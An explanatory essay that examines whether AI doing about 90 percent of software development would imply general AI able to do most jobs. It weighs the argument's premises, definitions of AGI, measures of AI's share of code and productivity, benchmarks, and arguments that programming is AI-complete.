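# Does automating about 90 percent of software development imply general AI that can do most human jobs?

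## The argument, step by step

AI agents have so far affected software development more than any other occupation. Kahn reported in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (2026) that by February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both said AI largely wrote the code behind their newest models. People disagree about what this means for other jobs. One view is that it means a great deal, because software development is a broad skill.

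The argument starts with the abilities that software development requires, which include planning, learning about unfamiliar subjects, finding out what other people want and working out why something has gone wrong. Most office jobs require the same abilities. On this argument, an AI that could do about 90 percent of software development could also do nearly every other job, or at least nearly every job that people do at a computer. It would therefore be general AI, meaning AI that can match or beat people at nearly all work.

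A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as fixing a bug or drafting a contract. An occupation is a kind of job, made up of many tasks and the responsibility for them. The AI systems at issue are language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time, and companies train them in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment in very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that pretraining has two separate effects, giving the model knowledge and forming general procedures for solving problems. In reinforcement learning, the later stage, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. Pretraining text covers almost every subject, but reinforcement learning covers only the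 tasks the company chooses. An observer might therefore be able to infer a lot or very little about an AI's other skills from its skill at programming, depending on which stage produced that skill.

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects its own programs to reach a goal. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) describes working with one. He tells the agent in plain English what an app should do and roughly how it should look. The agent then writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons, and fixes what falls short before giving him the app to try.

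### The five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. AI does about 90 percent of a software developer's work.
2. That work uses general abilities, such as planning, learning an unfamiliar field and communicating with people.
3. Abilities that an AI shows in software carry over to other fields.
4. Other jobs need little that software work does not.
5. Being able to do a job's tasks amounts to being able to do the job.

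Suppose a hospital asks a developer for a new payroll program. The developer has to learn how the hospital pays for night shifts, ask the payroll office about cases the request left out, decide what to build first, write the code, and trace the cause when a nurse's payslip comes out wrong. An AI that did nearly all of this would seem to have general abilities. If those abilities carry over to other work, an AI that learned the overtime rules in order to program them could also apply them as a payroll clerk. If the clerk's job requires no other abilities, the AI could do every task in it. And if the job consists only of those tasks, the hospital could give it to the AI.

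Each step can fail separately. The meaning of "90 percent" depends on whether one counts lines of code, tasks or working hours, and these can differ widely. Second Thoughts' *I’m a Senior Software Engineer* says that many people probably overestimate how much of their time engineers spend writing code.

The argument also needs general abilities to be necessary for the 90 percent. If they are needed mostly for the remaining tenth, an AI could do the rest without them. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described his own job in a way that raises this problem. According to Fortune (2026), he said that AI had relieved him of the tedious work of coding and left him more time for deciding what to build, talking to users, thinking about large systems and collaborating with his team. These tasks require the general abilities on which the argument relies, and in his account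 he still largely did them himself.

Whether an AI's programming abilities transfer to another job is a separate question from whether they are all the job requires. An AI might bring all its programming abilities to social work and still lack something the job needs, such as a sense of when a client is hiding something. Or a job might require no other kinds of ability, and the AI might still fail at it because its planning works only on code.

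In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reject the step from automating tasks to automating jobs, even for programmers. They describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that greater capability alone will not remove the other two.

Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up. If every premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but this argument would not establish it.

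### What counts as general AI

General AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and whether the argument could succeed depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Karpathy recalled a stricter standard from the company's early days, telling Patel that AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at human level or better. An AI that outperformed people at three quarters of all such work would meet the charter's standard but fall well short of the one Karpathy recalls. Neither definition excludes physical work.

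Many people now do leave it out, which Karpathy calls "a pretty major concession". He guesses that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy consists of work that someone could do from home, though he said he did not know the real numbers. But even if the true share were 40 percent, twice his upper estimate, an AI that could do every computer job would still leave most of the economy's work to people. Proving that AI is general in this narrower sense therefore does not prove that it can do most human jobs.

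Two current definitions of AGI use the narrower sense. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. One standard in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is the ability to automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though it allows that the world might not have enough computing power to automate them all at once. This standard measures what AI could do in a given job, so AI could meet it even if employers were slow to adopt the technology.

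People sometimes use "AGI" without any standard for what counts. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing on the model GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", although the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter had not changed. Asked about AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an Axios report that the blog Tech Trenches relayed.

The argument from software has a serious chance of being right only if it is limited to work done at a computer. Developing software gives an AI no practice at wiring a house or lifting a patient, so physical jobs plainly require substantial abilities that software work does not. Extending the conclusion to those jobs would require a separate argument about robots.

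### Three meanings of "implies"

People who say that automated software development implies general AI may mean any of three things.

On the requirement reading, no AI could do 90 percent of software development without also being able to do most other jobs. On the evidence reading, which is weaker, an AI that can do the software work can probably do most other jobs already. On the causal reading, the AI that writes the software need not be general. It would speed up AI research, which depends heavily on programming, and researchers would soon build a later system that was general.

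An example from ordinary life keeps these apart. Suppose that Ana passes a written law exam in French.

- Nobody could pass it without being able to read French, so passing requires that ability. If her examiner already knew that she grew up in Paris, though, the result was no new evidence about her French, and it did not cause her to know the language.
- Her pass makes it likely that she would also do well in a history exam, since both reward memory and clear writing. This is evidence without requirement or cause. Some good lawyers are hopeless at history, and passing a law exam teaches nobody any.
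- The pass gets Ana a well-paid job, she spends the money on flying lessons, and two years later she can fly a plane. Here the pass was a cause. Yet the exam did not require a pilot's skill, and on the day she passed it was no sign that she had any.

Passing the test required Ana to read French, and her pass gave the examiner no new evidence of this only because the examiner already knew she could. Her pass would have proved it to a stranger. Nobody knows in advance whether a new AI system is general, so if the requirement reading were true, automated software development would be conclusive evidence of general AI. The reverse does not follow, because automated software development could be good evidence of general AI without requiring it.

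In AI, such evidence could come from a common origin. If a company trains the same model on programming and bookkeeping, the two skills will tend to appear together, so seeing one is a good reason to expect the other, even if neither depends on the other. A company might also build a system that programs extremely well but can do nothing else, use it to greatly speed up its research, and develop general AI a year later. In that case, only the causal reading would be true.

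A single AI that did 90 percent of software development but could not do most other jobs would refute the requirement reading. It would take many such AIs to refute the evidence reading. No number of them would refute the causal reading, which would fail if AI research ran short of something that faster programming cannot supply, such as computing power for experiments or data about how other kinds of work are done.

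The first two readings use the five premises. The premises must hold for every possible AI system to show that automating software development requires general AI, but they need to hold only for the kinds of system that companies actually build if the automation is just meant to be evidence of general AI. The causal reading doesn't need the premise that programming skill carries over to other fields, but it needs another premise instead, that faster programming leads, through AI research, to systems with the missing abilities.

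### Who makes the argument

The idea behind the requirement reading is older than language models. *Automated Software Engineering*, an Aalto University course page, summarises an earlier article's conclusion that a system able to write any program for any user would have to be an expert in every field. Later, writers on internet forums called programming "AGI-complete". They borrowed "complete" from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class.

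One forum commenter, writing some years before coding agents became practical, argued that if programming is AGI-complete, AI would not automate it while the rest of the world carried on as usual. All AGI-complete work would be automated at about the same time, rather than some of it in four years and the rest seven years later. The commenter also pointed out that anything AI can do before general AI arrives cannot have been AGI-complete. The label therefore gives no early warning of general AI. If AI automated programming but not other occupations, someone who had believed programming was AGI-complete could conclude that it never was.

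Matt Shumer, co-founder and chief executive of the AI writing tools company OthersideAI, brought the argument to a much larger audience with an essay in February 2026. According to Kahn, it drew more than 55 million views on X within a day. Shumer argues that other professions are about to go through what programmers have just been through. He writes that his company no longer needs him for the technical part of his job. He expects the same in law, finance, medicine, accounting and several other fields, and cites an estimate of one to five years from the people who build the systems. He expects this because he sees AI as "a general substitute for cognitive work" that improves at everything simultaneously. He thinks robots will take on physical work later.

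Shumer's argument mostly fits the evidence reading. He treats programming as an early sign of an ability that already extends further, and he does not try to show that programming would be impossible without that ability. His argument is also partly causal. Kahn reports that, according to Shumer, AI companies concentrate on coding because it helps them build their next models.

Shumer's evidence is thin. His account of his own working day bears on how much of a developer's work AI can do, but it covers only one kind of work, building new apps for a client who also judges the result. His main evidence that the ability carries over to other fields is the managing partner of a large law firm, who uses AI for hours every day and expects it to do most of his work before long. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objected that Shumer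 gave no data for his claims about reliability. Kahn objected that most professions have nothing like the automatic tests that show whether a program works. The word "simultaneously" also fits poorly with Shumer's own remark, which Kahn relays, that gains in other fields sometimes arrive about a year after those in coding. Shumer himself expects AI to be delayed elsewhere by the need for trust built over years, physical presence and a licensed person to take legal responsibility, among other things, though a critic could regard some of these as parts of the job.

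Shumer's claims about programming have stronger support. Karpathy had told Patel that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee and that fixing them would take about a decade. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents basically did not work before December 2025 and basically had worked since (reproduced in Willison 2026). This is a striking change because he had thought the industry was overpromising, but he was describing programming, not accountancy or law. Cherny's forecast is as broad as Shumer's; Fortune reported his prediction that AI would spread to almost all computer-based work.

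The causal reading is most popular inside the AI companies. According to Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google see AI-written code as the fastest route to AGI, as well as a source of revenue. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) says it is almost the default story of AI progress that general superintelligence will come soon after AI research is automated. He rejects this story, arguing that AI becomes good at what it can practise and that AI companies lack the data for it to practise most things.

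None of these people states the argument with a 90 percent threshold, and that version has no clear originator. The number is common in two related debates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of all code within three to six months (Fortune, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to set the conditions and goals, at least for a while. Alexander's 90 percent, which is easy to confuse with Amodei's, is a share of knowledge-work jobs rather than of code, and he uses it to define AGI.

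## What counts as 90 percent of software development

Amodei's forecast of March 2025 concerned lines of code, but many people took it as a forecast about programmers' jobs. Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, pressed him on the difference in February 2026. Amodei answered with a scale of five steps:

1. AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100 percent of the lines of code.
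3. AI does 90 percent of end-to-end software tasks, meaning tasks that run from a request to a working result.
4. AI does 100 percent of the end-to-end tasks that engineers have today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

End-to-end tasks include much besides writing code. Amodei's examples were compiling programs, setting up clusters of computers, testing features and writing memos. He said that AI writing 90 percent of the lines was "a very weak criterion", and that people had misunderstood it as a claim that companies would no longer need 90 percent of their engineers. Even when AI does all of today's tasks, he expects engineers to find new work at a higher level, such as managing the AI, but he thinks demand for them will eventually fall by 90 percent.

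That last step depends on customers as well as on AI. If AI let each engineer produce ten times as much and customers wanted no more software than before, employers would need 90 percent fewer engineers. With the same AI, they would need as many engineers as before if customers wanted ten times as much software.

The percentages also depend on what counts as part of the job. Patel objected that Amodei, as a kind of software engineer himself, writes long memos about his vision. Amodei replied that such memos are the company's job rather than the software engineer's, though he accepted that engineers write design documents. With a narrower definition of the job, AI can do 90 percent of it sooner, but that is weaker evidence of what else the AI can do.

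### Why lines of code are a weak measure

Patel compared AI to a compiler, and Amodei agreed. A compiler translates code written by people into machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Early programmers wrote these instructions by hand. Compilers now write nearly all of them, so by this count programming has been almost fully automated for decades. Programmers kept their jobs because they moved on to describing what they wanted in languages that are easier to use.

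A compiler writes almost every line of a program, if we count machine instructions as lines, without having any of the general abilities that the argument from software relies on. It can't learn how a hospital pays for night shifts or notice that a request makes no sense.

Coding agents do more than compilers because they can work from requests in ordinary language that leave out many details. An agent could write 100 percent of the lines, but how much of the thinking it does depends on the request. If an engineer tells it to add a button in a certain file that calls a certain function, the engineer has already done most of the thinking. The engineer might instead ask for an easier way for accountants to get their figures out of the program, and leave the agent to work out that they need a spreadsheet.

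Lines of code also differ in value. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of low-value code. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and starts asking an AI for another 9,000 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would have bothered to build without it. AI now writes 90 percent of the engineer's code, but the engineer's original work takes as long as it did before.

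### The 2025 forecast and the figures since

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months and said it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, disagreed and expected about 20 to 30 percent.

The six months ended in September 2025. Amodei then told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

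Redwood Research checked the claim in October 2025, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic's staff. It read the forecast charitably, as being about Anthropic alone, and still judged it false. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. Only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. With single-use scripts included, AI's share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. Redwood Research expected the forecast to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it.

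According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By October the share was 90 percent, according to the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. If both figures count the same kind of code, the forecast came true for Anthropic as a whole, but up to about a year late.

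Some engineers got there much sooner. In January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that AI had written all of Cherny's code for more than two months. Cherny had therefore reached the second step of Amodei's scale while he still had a full-time job.

Shares outside Anthropic are lower:

- Google said that AI generated 75 percent of its new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets this beside a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar. On average they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025.
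- On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, agents started over 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, as reported by Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change that someone can accept or reject, so this is a share of proposals rather than of finished work.

These figures are percentages of different totals, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. But Krishna's 20 to 30 percent now looks too low. Amodei was closer on how large the share would get, at least at the companies that build AI, though he expected it too soon.

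### How much faster 90 percent makes the work

Hours show more than lines do about how much work AI has taken over. A simple formula, known as Amdahl's law after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, relates the share of the work that AI speeds up to the overall gain. Suppose AI makes a share *a* of an engineer's working time go *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − *a* hours for the part that AI leaves alone, plus *a*/*s* hours for the part it speeds up. The total speed-up is therefore

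1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Suppose AI can help with 90 percent of an engineer's 40-hour week, or 36 hours. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, it takes 3.6 hours. The other 4 hours don't change, so the week's work takes 7.6 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the engineer would still need the 4 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 10 times.

This assumes that the 90 percent is a share of hours. If it is a share of tasks, the result can be very different, because the tasks that AI does first are often short. Suppose the same engineer does 50 tasks in a week, of which 45 are small and take 24 hours in total, or about half an hour each. The other five take 16 hours, or a little over three hours each. An AI that did all the small tasks would have automated 90 percent of the tasks but only 60 percent of the hours. Even if it did them instantly, the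 engineer would still have 16 hours of work left, so the speed-up would be 2.5 times.

| Share of hours that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The formula also assumes that the remaining work doesn't grow, but it often does, because somebody has to check what the AI wrote. If checking added 4 hours to the engineer's remaining 4, the maximum speed-up would fall from 10 times to 5.

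Many companies seem to have this problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45 percent of whom named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in that answer. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, and that review is now the only filter left.

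AI could take over the checking too. In the same survey, 47 percent said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. Anthropic uses an automated reviewer on its own code, but estimates that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Measured speed-ups

Researchers call the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work coding uplift. Estimates of it vary widely.

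METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR believes this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

At the other end, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Respondents were guessing at their own productivity and work for the company that sells the tool, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Still, seven months earlier, surveys of its staff had put coding uplift at only about 1.25 times. If staff overestimated by a similar proportion each time, the increase was real even though the estimates were too high.

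Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but saying that AI saved Anthropic four years would be misleading, because without AI the company would probably have left most of those errors alone.

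Ordinary software companies report smaller gains. In an Atlassian survey described in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. Saving ten hours in a 40-hour week is a speed-up of 1.33 times, so most of the developers now report less than that. The share fell even though the models improved greatly that year. One possible reason is that managing and correcting the AI's output uses up the time it saves. Another is that developers have got used to AI and no longer remember how long things took without it.

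The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from records of work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that had not yet, assuming the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30 percent more lines of code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. But the number of issues they resolved, meaning pieces of work that reached users, showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms were simply taking on bigger issues.

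Code review explains much of the gap. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The study found no measurable effect on employment either, though for engineers it can't rule out a decline of up to 13.8 percent.

These results count against treating lines of code as a measure of automation. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do, because the averages include engineers who hardly use the agent their firm has bought. The data also end in March 2026, before the strongest current models came out.

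One forecaster estimates that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding once AI makes software development roughly 20 times faster. Both METR's figure and Anthropic's are far below this. By Amdahl's law, a 20-fold speed-up requires AI to speed up at least 95 percent of the hours. A fourfold speed-up requires at least 75 percent, and a 1.2-fold speed-up requires only 17 percent.

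These numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because they measure different things. METR's experiment measured how quickly developers finish their tasks. Anthropic's poll was about total output, which can rise because people start projects they would once have skipped. Chen and Stratton averaged across whole firms. The figure of 20 times is a guess about a situation that hasn't happened yet, in which a company's AI could manage without engineers. The developers in METR's study and the researchers at Anthropic also do different work with different models.

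More fundamentally, uplift measures how much AI helps people develop software, and a tool can help a great deal without being able to do the job alone. A calculator may make an accountant's arithmetic a hundred times as fast, but it can't decide which expenses are deductible.

### Tests and real sessions

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, come closer to measuring what AI can do alone. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real codebase, and the model has to fix the bug and pass the project's own tests. Anthropic reports that models went from low single-digit scores to nearly full marks in two years. The length of the software tasks that models can reliably complete has also grown quickly. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR found that Claude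 Mythos Preview could do tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

Code can pass every test and still be unwanted, for example because it duplicates something the project already has or is too tangled for the next engineer to change safely. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the SWE-bench benchmark, was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

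FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, sets a stricter standard by grading a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, with 49.1 percent. So the strongest models produce an acceptable change on about half of these tasks, although they score close to the maximum on the older test.

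A 49 percent score on a benchmark does not mean that AI can do 49 percent of software development. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are difficult for current models, because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. A model that scores 49 percent on these tasks might do 90 percent of ordinary ones. For the same reason, a perfect score on SWE-bench does not mean that AI can fix every bug.

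Evidence from real work avoids this problem but has others. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested settings one by one until it found the obscure one responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally have taken two to three days. This end-to-end task required diagnosis as well as coding. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions counted as successes, and the people who set the tasks were experts in using Claude.

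Success rates among outside users depend heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Where users had at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 91 to 92 percent of sessions achieved at least part of what the user wanted, but only 28 to 33 percent were verified as successes by hard evidence such as passing tests. Many of the others may have succeeded without leaving such evidence, so the true rate of full success probably lies between the two.

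The same study used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and classify them as planning or execution. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions.

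Planning is one of the general abilities that software development is supposed to require. If a person decides what the AI should build and when the program is finished, a successful result is partly evidence of that person's abilities. An observer who saw only the finished program would give the AI too much credit.

But the study shows who did the planning, not who could have done it. People may keep decisions for themselves because they have preferences about the result, or because they don't yet trust the agent. Some users do hand over most of the planning. In sessions where Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight where the user kept control of the execution. The study also left out sessions in which agents run without a person at the keyboard, where Claude presumably makes more of the decisions.

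### The measure the argument needs

For the argument's first premise to support a conclusion about general ability, "90 percent" should mean 90 percent of the hours developers worked before AI. Those hours should come from end-to-end tasks that AI can complete without a person making the decisions along the way. This is a stricter version of the third step on Amodei's scale.

The 90 percent has to be a share of working hours because a count of tasks gives a half-hour fix the same weight as a week spent redesigning a payroll system. The hours have to be those worked before AI because automation changes how people spend their time. If AI instantly did 36 hours of an engineer's 40-hour week and the engineer went home after the other 4, a survey of those 4 hours would show no automation.

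The AI also has to make the developer's decisions. Otherwise a person may be doing the planning and working out what the client needs, while the AI does something closer to what a compiler does. A person can still choose the goal, as a client does when hiring a developer, and can reject the result. But if someone has to keep telling the AI which approach to take, a person is still doing part of the developer's work.

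The measure also concerns what AI can do, even if employers are slow to adopt it. A direct test would take a random sample of tasks from developers at many kinds of employer and record how long each task had taken a person. It would then give an AI the original request and the same access the developer had, including the chance to question the client. The score would be the share of the total hours that went to tasks where the client accepted the AI's work. None of the line counts, surveys or benchmarks does this. As of December 2026, AI has passed or is very close to 90 percent by lines of code at Anthropic, but no one has shown that it would score 90 percent on this test. Even that score would leave a tenth of the hours to people, and those hours may be the ones that draw most on general abilities.

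## Whether software work requires the skills of every other job

The best reason to think that only general AI could do 90 percent of software development (the requirement reading) is that almost every trade uses software, and the people who write it have to learn how the trade works. A pharmacy's program has to catch dangerous drug combinations. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that a payroll program embodies knowledge of accounting and taxes.

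### What a developer has to know

In 1988 the computer scientists Charles Rich and Richard Waters used this observation in an argument about automatic programming, the long-running attempt in AI to make computers write programs. They wanted to correct what they called the "cocktail party" description of it, in which a user who knows only their own field writes a brief request, and a system that knows only programming turns it into an efficient program. The imagined system deals directly with users, works equally well in every field and needs no human help.

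Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, later restated the argument with an example. A large company needs a new accounting system, and four people usually take part:

- A manager notices the need and writes a short, vague request. The manager may know only the rudiments of accounting.
- An accounting expert turns the request into detailed requirements that other accountants could assess. The expert needs only a rough idea of what programs can do.
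- A systems analyst translates the requirements into a technical specification, which takes a good understanding of accounting and extensive knowledge of programming.
- A programmer writes the code. The programmer can get by with little accounting, but the system is very unlikely to work if the programmer knows none.

Someone who knows nothing about programming never deals directly with someone who knows nothing about accounting. A system that turned the manager's request into a finished program would have to replace the other three people, so it would need an accountant's expertise. If it did the same for users in every field, it would need expertise in all of them. According to Aalto University, the 1988 paper included even fields that nobody has invented yet.

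The argument depends on requests being short. Rich and Waters held that people can describe something briefly only to a listener who knows enough to fill in the rest. In their example of a cash machine, it is easy to say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and chooses an amount. This leaves out what each screen should display, how to stop the bank's own staff from stealing passwords, and what should happen if the line to the central computer fails. According to University of Texas at Austin course notes on the 1988 paper, error handling makes up most of some programs. Since no request can cover everything, the developer has to make sensible guesses about what the client would want. The developer also has to advise the client, for example that a slightly different request would make the program much faster.

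Rich and Waters meant this as a reason not to expect such a system. They saw no hint that AI was close to expertise in every field, and they thought conversation in ordinary language was far beyond it. Language models have made both judgements out of date. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, which used to look like the main obstacle, so it can explain depreciation or drug interactions before anyone trains it to write software for accountants or pharmacists.

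But someone can know a trade well enough to write its software without being able to practise it. Whoever writes the pharmacy program needs to know which drugs interact, but doesn't need to notice when a customer has misunderstood the dose. In the accounting example, the programmer needs to know far less accounting than the expert does, so how much an AI must know depends on how many of the four roles it fills.

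Developers as a group write software for every trade, but each developer learns only a few trades. An AI that did all software development would have to cover every trade, while one that did 90 percent could be useless for some of them. If software for each of 50 trades took up 2 percent of developers' hours, an AI that did all the work for 45 trades and none for the other five would still do 90 percent of the total.

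### Programming as an AI-complete problem

Calling programming "AI-complete" is an attempt to state precisely the claim that software work requires the skills of every other job. It relies on the computer science concept of reduction, in which problem A is at least as hard as problem B if anyone with a solver for A could easily use it to solve B.

Multiplication and squaring are a simple example. Anyone who can multiply can also square a number, by multiplying it by itself. Less obviously, someone who can only square numbers can multiply them too, with the help of some adding, subtracting and halving:

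*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*²) / 2

To multiply 7 by 5, you can square their sum, 12, to get 144, subtract their squares, 49 and 25, and halve the remaining 70 to get 35. Multiplication and squaring each reduce to the other, so neither is much harder. The formula proves this because it gives exact instructions for turning one solver into the other.

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete", and most people who use it offer no such instructions. *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to problems that require human-level intelligence to solve, and calls them "just too hard". Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a person does. LessWrong's *AI-complete* also notes that people usually use the term just to convey how difficult a problem is. Used this way, the label is a guess about difficulty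 and can be wrong.

In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy imagines an oracle that can answer any question that at least one human could answer. He calls a problem AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a reasonably fast procedure, called a reduction, can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. His first example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and tries to tell it from a person. His reduction relies on the fact that any question people can answer could come up in the test, so a machine that always passed could answer them all.

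He then defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into a program that meets all its requirements, including the unstated ones. A machine that could do this for every description could be used to pass the Turing test. Each time the judge said something, someone could have the machine write a program that replies as an average human would, run the program and send the judge its output. Yampolskiy concludes that programming is "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem. He doesn't call it AI-complete, because some programming assignments may be beyond any human.

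The reduction works, but it uses very odd programming assignments. If the judge asks what to say to a friend who has lost her job, the program needs only one line to print a good answer, and the only hard part is thinking of that answer. The proof shows that someone could disguise any problem as a request for a program, but not that the requests developers actually receive contain all those problems. Clients hardly ever ask for such programs, so an AI could fail at every disguised question of this kind and still do 90 percent of developers' work.

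Somebody has to specify what an accounting program should do and check that it does it, so being able to write the program isn't enough to do accounting. A more natural version of the reduction leaves out this work. In that version, an AI that can write any program can do accounting because it can write a program that does accounting. This sounds convincing because accounting programs already exist.

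Suppose a company pays $12,000 on 1 December for a year's insurance. A simple program written by an AI might record the whole $12,000 as a cost of the current year. The program would run without errors and the books would balance, but an accountant would see that only December's $1,000 belongs to this year and the other $11,000 belongs to the next. If an accountant put the rule for splitting the payment in the request and checked the results, the AI has built a tool for accountants, as human developers have done for decades, and may have needed little knowledge of accounting. If the AI worked out the rule and noticed the mistake, it already knew accounting before it wrote the program. Either way, the ability to write programs did not produce the ability to do accounts.

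The natural version works best for jobs whose rules people have already written down and whose results they have recorded. Accounting rules are public, for example, and companies keep old accounts. If the AI could understand the rules, it could write a program, run it on ten years of past transactions and compare the results with accounts that auditors have approved. Nobody would have to specify or check anything by hand for the parts of accounting that such records capture. This method would help much less with family mediation, which has no rulebook of this kind and no archive of correct answers.

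### First and last to be automated

*How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) reaches nearly the same conclusion as Rich and Waters, but by considering what engineers do once machines have taken over part of their work. In 2000, a web developer who wanted a page to keep loading new items as the reader scrolled had to write a lot of code by hand. By 2025, a few lines were enough, because the developer could use code others had already written. The number of software engineers nevertheless grew over those 25 years.

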